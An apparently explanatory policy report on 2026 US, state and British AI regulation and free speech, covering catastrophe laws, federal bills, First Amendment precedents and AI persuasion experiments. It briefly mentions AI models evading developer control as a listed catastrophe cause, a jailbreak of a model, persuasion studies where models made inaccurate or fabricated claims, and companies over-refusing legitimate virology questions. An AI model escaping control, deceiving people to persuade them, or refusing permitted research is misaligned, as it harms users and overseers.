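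Regular meetings between an industry and a government that wants something from it can become a channel for other requests. Like the accord, the European code of conduct of 2016 began as a voluntary promise on one subject. But European officials had threatened legislation, whereas Trump was offering the accord as a substitute for legislation. Londoño (2026) of Cato, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step", three months after denouncing the summer's improvised licensing.

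### From a cyber condition to a content condition

Before the order existed, Loesel made the best-known version of the prediction about speech. If a company cannot earn money from a model until the government approves it, officials can ask for concessions. At first they might ask for proof that the model won't help users build a cyber weapon. A later administration could ask for proof that it doesn't produce answers officials consider harmful, or tell the company to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". The demands could change without a new law, because the company would be bargaining for its revenue each time.

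Londoño adds that the temptation is greater with AI than with medicines, because people use AI to write and make pictures. An official who delays a chatbot to punish its maker may also influence what millions of people read, while delaying a heart drug achieves nothing for the official beyond the punishment.

Events in the summer of 2026 confirmed part of this. The government used its control over access to get a concession, since Fable 5 was more restricted when it returned than before it became unavailable. This happened in private, and the public can see only the terms that show in the product. If officials had also asked for a change in how the model discussed immigration, outsiders would have had trouble detecting it.

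There is no public report that they did, however, or that the government has held up any release over political content. The reported objection to Fable 5 concerned hacking, and Frazier and Londoño mention no political demand, though they would have had every reason to. There is less evidence on GPT-5.6 because the White House gave no public account of its request. Loesel describes a real means of pressure, but its extension from cyber risk to opinions is still a prediction.

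Loesel supports the forecast with the example of China, which required companies to register algorithms from 2022 and to submit generative AI services for security assessments from 2023. Loesel says these requirements were light at first, but regulators gradually turned them into a licence by withholding approval until a model conformed to "core socialist values". The example is a fair warning that any registry could grow into a licence. But China's 2023 rules required AI services to uphold those values from the start, so the example does not show a technical review turning into a political one.

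CAISI, the alternative that Loesel recommends, also has a weakness in that it has already measured political content, by scoring models on Chinese government narratives. The NSA's classified benchmark covers only cyber capability, at least as the order words it, so the NSA has the better record on this narrow point. But CAISI publishes much of its work, which is why the narrative scores are known.

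The opposing argument is that reviewing powerful models early can help defenders. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software is equally useful to the hospital and to an extortionist, and whoever uses it first has the advantage. Delaying public release by a month lets the hospital use it first. The Congressional Research Service similarly says that agencies can test a model for offensive and defensive uses before the public has it, and may catch weaknesses or routes to abuse sooner.

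Companies are also poor judges of whether they are moving too fast. According to a New York Times report that Duball summarises, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. An outside tester with no product to launch has less reason to ignore such concerns. Anthropic protested against the June letter but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by Congress and based on technical facts.

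The Congressional Research Service points out that a review office holding details of every powerful model, along with reports of unpatched software flaws, would be an attractive target for spies. It also notes that 30 days may be too short to find what matters. These are reasons to improve the tests, but improving them doesn't require asking a model about politics. Testers can check whether code breaks into a server, which makes a cyber condition easier to limit than a condition about harm in general.

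The administration already sets terms on ideological bias for its suppliers, which is a better reason to expect pressure on content than anything in the June order. So far it has done so through purchasing contracts, where it has an open legal basis and a company can decline the sale. But it might be tempted to raise the subject while a company is waiting for clearance to release its main product, when refusing would be much harder.

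### Retaliation against Anthropic

The Pentagon raised a different danger in March when it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk over the company's limits on using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label is mainly meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic is an American company that was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose.

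Anthropic sued in two courts, and each issued a preliminary ruling. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that Anthropic would probably prove that officials had punished it for criticising them in public, which the First Amendment forbids. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation made under another statute, mainly because it thought the military's interests outweighed the financial harm to one company.

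The San Francisco case was still open in June, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for judgment without a trial. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026), writing for the group, call the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an example of retaliation, though critics often cite it as proof that AI safety powers turn into speech control. A mandate grows when officials apply a rule to subjects it did not originally cover, but they can use a power to retaliate against somebody who has annoyed them without changing what the rule covers. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove two safeguards, and it punished the company with a purchasing law that has nothing to do with testing models.

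The designation makes the June letter look worse, because Anthropic had offended the administration three months earlier and was the only company to receive an export order. But the White House also asked OpenAI to wait, and the Commerce Department let Fable 5 return within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a simple wish to ruin Anthropic. By the end of September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed an accord with the president. The jailbreak may have frightened officials, who may also have been less willing than usual to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt.

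Political interference in testing and retaliation against companies need different remedies. A clause limiting review to cyber capability would help keep politics out of the NSA's tests, but it would not have protected Anthropic, because the government used purchasing law against the company in March and export law in June. Companies are protected from retaliation only if officials must publish their reasons, treat competitors alike and defend their decisions promptly in court. The voluntary framework guarantees none of this, which is partly why Cato's writers, who dislike most regulation, asked Congress to replace it with a statute.

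## Laws written to cover catastrophes and leave speech alone

States had already passed laws on catastrophic AI risk when Cato writers called for Congress to replace the improvised federal review with a statute. California passed its law, which covers frontier models, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with close copies. All three laws define catastrophic risk by a number of casualties or an amount of damage, and by a short list of causes that doesn't include falsehood or political persuasion.

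Laws aimed at catastrophes are unusual. Most state AI laws and bills deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, according to *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

### One definition in three states

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

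- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it (theft here includes fraud);
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore can't claim this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same information. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

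The second cause covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out with nobody supervising. A criminal who directs the model step by step is supervising it, so that attack may fall outside the definition however much damage it does. SB 53 would then leave out part of what people usually mean by catastrophic misuse, including some of the hacking that worried federal officials in 2026.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The first version covered weapons and a wide range of crimes that a model might commit on its own. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced that scope with California's definition and list of specified crimes.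 New York also dropped a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the part of the bill closest to a prior restraint.

Illinois was the third to pass such a law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the first such audit any state has required of these companies.

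| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Threshold | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Office in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
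| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and put the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving officials the means to check their claims.

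SB 53 does not specify what a company's model must refuse, and it gives no one in California the power to stop a release. It requires developers to publish any general restrictions on how people may use a model. A company that forbids campaign messages, for example, has to disclose that, which should help users who worry about hidden political rules. The law's only provision about truth bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

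The conservative American Enterprise Institute accepts this general approach. In its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues for starting with mandatory disclosure because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Starting with disclosure is also fairly safe for speech, since an official who can only demand a risk report has less leverage than one who can withhold permission.

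Any change to the definitions in SB 53 needs a vote of the California legislature. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but does not require it to review "catastrophic risk". Congress gave CISA no comparable boundary. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text that one chamber sent to the other, is looser than SB 53 because it would let the emergency agency recommend updates to any part of the law, though legislators would still have to adopt them.

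An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the final law halved it.

### A pathogen, a faked video and a vaccine claim

If a user asks a frontier model how to grow a dangerous bacterium and turn it into a spray that stays airborne in a railway station, a working protocol would be expert-level help with a biological weapon. A crowded station holds far more than 50 people, so the risk that the model will give such answers is a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Explaining how the same bacterium causes disease does not create such a risk, because the explanation doesn't show how to make a weapon and is available in any medical library.

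The difficult requests fall in between. A model might read twenty published papers, pick out the important steps and correct the mistakes. Every fact in its answer would be public, but the assembled recipe might exist nowhere else. The statute leaves open whether the papers already contain that recipe in "substantially similar form". A cautious company will assume they don't, and will refuse some legitimate requests from virologists.

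SB 53 requires a company to assess the risk, publish its precautions, follow them, and report the incident if people are hurt. A company that breaks its own plan can be fined up to $1 million. The law doesn't require the model to refuse even the plainest weapons request. But it also doesn't prohibit refusing too many biology questions, so it still gives companies a mild incentive towards collateral censorship of science.

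Now suppose the user wants a fake video in which a candidate for governor admits to taking a bribe. The request doesn't meet the threshold because nobody dies and no property is lost. If a riot over the video killed 60 people, the harm would meet the threshold, but the request still wouldn't qualify because the deaths didn't result from one of the required causes. The model didn't help with a weapon or escape anyone's control. A person was directing it, and making a false video is not murder, assault, extortion or theft.

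The vaccine claim is a better test because the deaths are easier to imagine. A model tells parents that the measles vaccine causes infertility, some of them believe it, and 200 children die in an outbreak. It is doubtful whether an outbreak fed by thousands of conversations is a "single incident". But even if a court decided it was, the claim would fall outside the definition, because spreading a false medical opinion is not one of the listed causes.

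A small change in the facts could bring the case under the law. If a model acting without supervision sold a fake measles cure and more than 50 buyers died, a prosecutor could call that theft by false pretence. The model's false statements would matter as part of a fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect.

Catastrophe laws exclude speech mainly through their lists of causes. Adding "health misinformation" to California's list could bring many opinions about vaccines under the law even if the casualty threshold stayed at 50, while cutting the threshold to five deaths would bring in none. The European Union's code of practice for large models, by contrast, includes harmful manipulation in its list. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of American state bills with foreign rules, finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and on scope.

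### The federal bills

In early June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In July they introduced a bill based on the draft, the FRONTIER Act.

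The Cato Institute reviewed the 269-page draft for effects on speech. Under the draft, outside auditors licensed by CAISI, called independent verification organisations, would regularly review each large developer. A company that knowingly misled people in its risk disclosures could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would also write voluntary standards for detecting, labelling and tracing AI-made content.

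Cato does not think the draft creates major new problems for speech, but it worries that standards, audits and large fines could together lead a developer to restrict its model's output as a precaution. Voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice once government buyers or courts start to expect them, and auditors have reasons to be aggressive. Cato would require that standards and compliance duties be content-neutral and suppress nothing beyond "limited, enumerated catastrophic harms".

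That clause would be useful even though the draft is mainly about catastrophes. The draft would give CAISI a role in both weapons audits and content labelling, the same mixture that made NIST's guidance easy to attack, and CAISI has already scored models on Chinese political narratives. CAISI would also gain indirect influence over developers through its power to license auditors, because auditors who depend on it for a licence will pay attention to whatever it seems to care about. A written limit would let the auditor or the company answer that a particular subject is outside CAISI's authority.

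To address jawboning, or government pressure on companies, section 141 of the draft would only have the commerce secretary study how officials deal with AI companies and what might restrain those officials. Cato considers this too little, given how much research already exists, and wants officials to disclose their communications with companies, with protection for classified and private information. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* lost because they could not trace particular decisions to particular officials, and disclosure would help with that problem. Within a week of the draft's release, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act, which is aimed at jawboning.

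The government openly used an export order to bring about the shutdown of Fable 5, so neither a study nor a disclosure rule would have prevented it. Cato also wants Congress to restrict export controls, tariffs and emergency declarations wherever officials could use them against AI speech. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) repeated in October that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits.

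The most disputed part of the draft is its effect on state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), writing for the legal research group LawAI, calls the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thinks that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good. Cato has the opposite complaint, that the override is too short and too narrow. The override would reach laws on developing AI but not laws on the many ways people use it. The odd result for speech is that Congress would displace state laws limited to catastrophes but leave many state rules about content in place.

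OpenAI took a similar position on federal law that month. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the company's proposal for a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into a national one.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

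The draft uses California's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the harm must also be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control. If the harm meets all these conditions, the Commerce Department may ask a federal court to block the model. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

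California uses the same numbers to determine what a company has to write down. Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may stop a model, which is a much more drastic step, and safety advocates think the draft's threshold for doing so is far too high. If a model might help someone start an epidemic next year, the risk could still not be imminent enough for the government to stop the model today.

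Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Charlie Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

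The draft also doesn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and it overrides state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Anyone worried about function creep will find this attractive, because an agency that can't write standards can't write one about misinformation. But relying on Congress is a serious drawback when models are improving so fast. SB 53 is less rigid, because an agency regularly reviews the technical terms while the legislature keeps control over the list of harms.

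Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reports that the episode put Anthropic, long seen as the company promoting safety, on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino as saying that the text also left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic fears a government that enforces rules against Anthropic more than one that cannot enforce rules against anyone. That fear is understandable after the events of March and June.

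### Are a model's answers and weights speech?

How far any of these laws could go depends partly on whether the First Amendment protects what an AI model produces. US courts have not settled this.

A fourteen-year-old boy killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company. Character.AI argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at that stage of the case that the words were speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

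The company's claim to free-speech protection is strongest where its staff have deliberately chosen what a model should say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as expression when the platform applies its own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether that would still be true if the platform's owners left the decisions to an AI system. A chatbot's developers train it towards certain values, but nobody at the company chooses or sees most of its sentences.

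Users have a simpler claim to free speech than models or their makers do. A campaigner who hands out a leaflet written by a model is speaking, just as they would be if they had typed it on a word processor. A ban on AI help with political leaflets would restrict the campaigner's speech even if the model and its maker had no rights of their own. This makes political content hard to regulate, whatever the courts decide about chatbots.

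The First Amendment gives less protection to weapons recipes. Since 1999, a federal statute has made it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the learner does. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted that a ban on expert advice to foreign terrorist groups restricted speech because of its content, but upheld the ban even for advice on peaceful methods. A narrow rule against expert help with biological weapons would have a good chance of being upheld on the same reasoning.

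A different question is whether weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, are protected speech. This matters most when a company publishes them for anyone to download. The nearest precedents concern computer code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California held that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. In 2000 an appeals court in Ohio held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

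But in 2001 a New York appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but reasoned that the order targeted what the program did when run. Model weights fit this case better than the others. Researchers can learn from studying weights, but programmers can't read them the way they read source code, and nearly everyone who downloads them wants to run the model. A court might therefore allow limits on weights that it would not allow on a scientific paper.

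The analogy is weaker for a model that describes how to make a nerve agent. The DVD program worked without anyone reading anything, but the model's answer causes harm only after a person reads it and acts on it, so a rule about the model's weights is partly a rule about what information people can get from it. The argument from function is much stronger for a model that breaks into servers by itself.

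### What a licence would need, and the hydrogen bomb case

If releasing a model counts as speech, a licensing law must pass the tests that courts apply to official censors. The leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), concerned a board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must go to court and prove its case, that any delay before the court rules must be short and fixed in advance, and that the court must decide promptly. Other rulings require definite standards, so that officials cannot refuse a permit because they dislike the speech.

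A system like the one for medicines, in which the maker must prove safety and wait for approval, would almost certainly fail these tests. The June 2026 export letter would do badly too, since Anthropic had to stop first and negotiate afterwards. But if courts treat a model as a product, the government could license it much as it licenses aircraft.

Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to satisfying *Freedman*. The department would have to go to court and prove a listed danger, and the judge would not have to defer to the department. These are among the features safety advocates dislike most. Even the requirement that the danger be imminent has a basis in constitutional law. In 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct,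 immediate, and irreparable damage".

The advocates could still get much of what they want. Congress could stop auditors from certifying themselves and direct judges to weigh the deaths a model might cause as well as the developer's losses. The First Amendment does not require self-certification, and neither change would make it easier to block a model for its politics.

On one occasion, an American court stopped a publication because it might help people build a weapon of mass destruction. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons, so the article was both political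 argument and technical information.

The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons even if a private citizen works it out alone. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a country build the bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine might lead to nuclear war, which would leave nobody with any rights to protect.

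The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November.

In *United States v. Progressive*, one federal judge blocked publication of technical information about a weapon under a statute that named the subject. His ruling doesn't bind any other court. It also doesn't establish that officials may run a standing system of permits, because he ruled on one article after hearing evidence about it. No higher court answered the hardest question in the case, which was whether the government can suppress a design that somebody has assembled from public facts. SB 53's exclusion for public information leaves much the same question open for designs that a model assembles.

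Morland's article also shows how hard it can be to stop the spread of information that other people can work out. An injunction against publishing a model's weights would be similarly hard to enforce once one copy was on the internet.

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed giving the state emergency power to shut down AI systems, along with baseline safety standards, compulsory outside oversight and a cap on AI self-improvement (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). This would greatly increase the state's power fourteen months after SB 53, which relies on disclosure. The proposal as reported does not cover opinions or falsehoods, so the law would become stronger but its subject would stay the same. But a shutdown power would make the definition of an emergency far more important than any definition in SB 53 has been so far. If legislators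 define an emergency without listing the causes that qualify, critics will have good reason to object.

### California's deepfake laws

California has also tried to regulate political falsehood directly. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes conservative videos online, posted a parody advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the ultimate diversity hire. Elon Musk shared it with millions of people. Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice like this should be illegal and promised to sign a bill.

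On 17 September Newsom signed several bills on deceptive election content. AB 2839 let people sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly distributed materially deceptive AI-made or altered content about candidates and elections in the months around a vote. Parody needed a label as large as the largest other text on the screen, and Kohls said the label would leave no room for anything else on his video. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content.

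Kohls sued the same day, and others joined the challenge, including Musk's company X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee. Judge John Mendez, in Sacramento, blocked most of AB 2839 within about two weeks, calling it a hammer where the state needed a scalpel. In August 2025 he struck it down under the First Amendment. He also struck down AB 2655, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Congress could change that statute, so the second ruling is a weaker barrier to such laws than the first. It may also give AI companies little protection, because their own models write the answers.

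California began regulating election deepfakes before it regulated catastrophic AI risk, so its deepfake laws don't show that regulating AI for catastrophes leads a state to regulate it for lies. Its first law on election deepfakes is from 2019, and the courts had struck down both of the 2024 laws before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk. In September 2024, twelve days after signing the deepfake bills, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on catastrophic risk.

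The catastrophic-risk bills and the deepfake bills also had different sponsors and worked differently. Scott Wiener, a state senator, sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The deepfake bills came from assembly members Marc Berman and Gail Pellerin. The deepfake laws relied on lawsuits and platforms' removal systems, while SB 53 relies on reports to an emergency office that has no part in judging election videos. The legislature had no weapons law to cite as authority for the deepfake laws.

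More than twenty other states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections, but only three have passed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Texas adopted its deepfake law in 2019, the same year as California, and both Republican-led and Democratic-led states followed. Legislators evidently didn't need a weapons safeguard to prompt them, so California's deepfake laws are better evidence that speech rules develop separately than that catastrophe safeguards widen into them.

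They do show that some of the same politicians want both kinds of control, and Newsom eventually signed laws of both kinds. A legislature that wanted content rules might one day try to add them to SB 53, using its existing publication duties. California tried that method on social media with AB 587, a 2022 law that made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In September 2024 a federal appeals court found that those reports probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects, and in February 2025 the state gave up the disputed provisions in a settlement. SB 53 also makes companies publish their policies, but those policies concern nerve agents and runaway models, and explaining them reveals much less about a company's politics.

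## Political persuasion: a security risk or protected speech?

California's SB 53 does not include political persuasion in its list of causes of catastrophe. European officials and Google include it in theirs, and OpenAI has listed it, dropped it and listed it again. They fear a model so persuasive that whoever controls it could swing an election. But candidates, newspapers and pamphleteers also try to change minds, so a safeguard against persuasion is much closer to control of political speech than a safeguard against nerve gas is.

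### The British institute's new name

Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's press release on the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

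Ten days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that his own department was handling the missing subjects through other programmes, including one that supports ways to reduce discrimination (Kyle, 2025). Britain had thus separated two kinds of work that Biden's order and NIST's guidance had combined.

British critics wanted the institute to do more of this work. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, as one of those alarmed by the change. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, calls the change backpedalling on a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation.

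A promise in a press release is a weak limit because a minister can drop it by issuing another. In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change" and that it would protect people from those who use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". A foreign campaign to sway a British election would fit that description, and could consist entirely of speech. The institute was already running experiments on political persuasion when Kyle spoke, and these lasted from December 2024 until May 2025.

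### Nineteen models and 707 political issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report the results of those experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The team came from the institute and four universities, and *Science* published the paper that December. In the experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Participants first rated how far they agreed with a political statement, from 0 to 100. The model then argued for its assigned position for up to ten exchanges, and the participants rated the statement again. The researchers balanced left-wing and right-wing positions across 707 issues and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

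Model size and the tailoring of messages to each voter, two common worries about AI persuasion, mattered less than expected. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points of persuasion, and giving it personal information about the participant added 0.4. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believe were the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the newer one differently after the initial stage.

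Persuasion also depended on the models' instructions. Models moved people 8.3 points when the researchers told them only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points when told to use facts and evidence. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than those given the simple instruction.

The researchers also trained a separate model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and the predictor picked one. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, at least matching an older version of GPT-4o. Safeguards in the largest companies' products would therefore not stop someone with modest resources from building a persuasive chatbot.

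The team then checked 466,769 factual claims by the models, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

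Persuasion depended on the number of claims, and making false ones doesn't seem to have helped. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that makes more than twenty claims in a few minutes may run short of accurate ones.

This research does not obviously break the promise about free speech. The institute measured what models can do and told nobody what to say, and it cannot order a company to change a model. Still, its researchers had to rate the accuracy of hundreds of thousands of political claims, and CISA's critics objected to an agency making such judgments. However, CISA passed complaints about particular posts to platforms, while the British team published averages.

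### Debaters, canvassers and petitions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, compares AI's persuasiveness with that of elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm.

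| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but did not improve their results by a statistically reliable amount. The AI's great advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters.

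The canvassing firm had also raised money for Save the Children for seven years, so the researchers tested donations. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Between five and ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered people a new choice.

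*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots urged British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, with their own names and email addresses. In the larger experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. Giving facts about the issue, the best method for changing opinions, was the worst of eight methods for collecting signatures. The chatbots got signatures mostly from people who already supported the cause. A safeguard that measured only changes of opinion would miss this effect, but political parties also try to get their supporters to act before an election.

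*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which talking to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

All of this evidence comes from people who agreed to take part in a study, usually for pay. The conversations with debaters and canvassers lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few voters will give a campaign's chatbot that long. The petitions and donations were real, but none of these experiments measured the effect of persuasive AI on an actual election.

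### Three lists of dangers

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a December 2023 plan for handling dangerous abilities, covered persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models that act on their own. OpenAI defined the highest level of danger as content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against that person's interests. The models in the British experiments were far below this level, since most people they talked to moved only part of the way along a scale.

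The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped persuasion in April 2025. It covers only severe harm, meaning "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To qualify for close tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not say which ones persuasion failed. Persuasion probably fits the last two least well, because propaganda is much older than chatbots and people can usually answer a misleading argument after hearing it.

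OpenAI reclassified persuasion as a matter for ordinary company policy, so a model's skill at it would no longer trigger the framework's strictest safeguards. The company kept its rules against using its products to manipulate political views or run political campaigns. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader problem for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, AI commentator Mowshowitz accepts that much of the response has to come from society but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI. Mowshowitz also reports that output from OpenAI's o3 model described the company's reasoning as "strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject of research.

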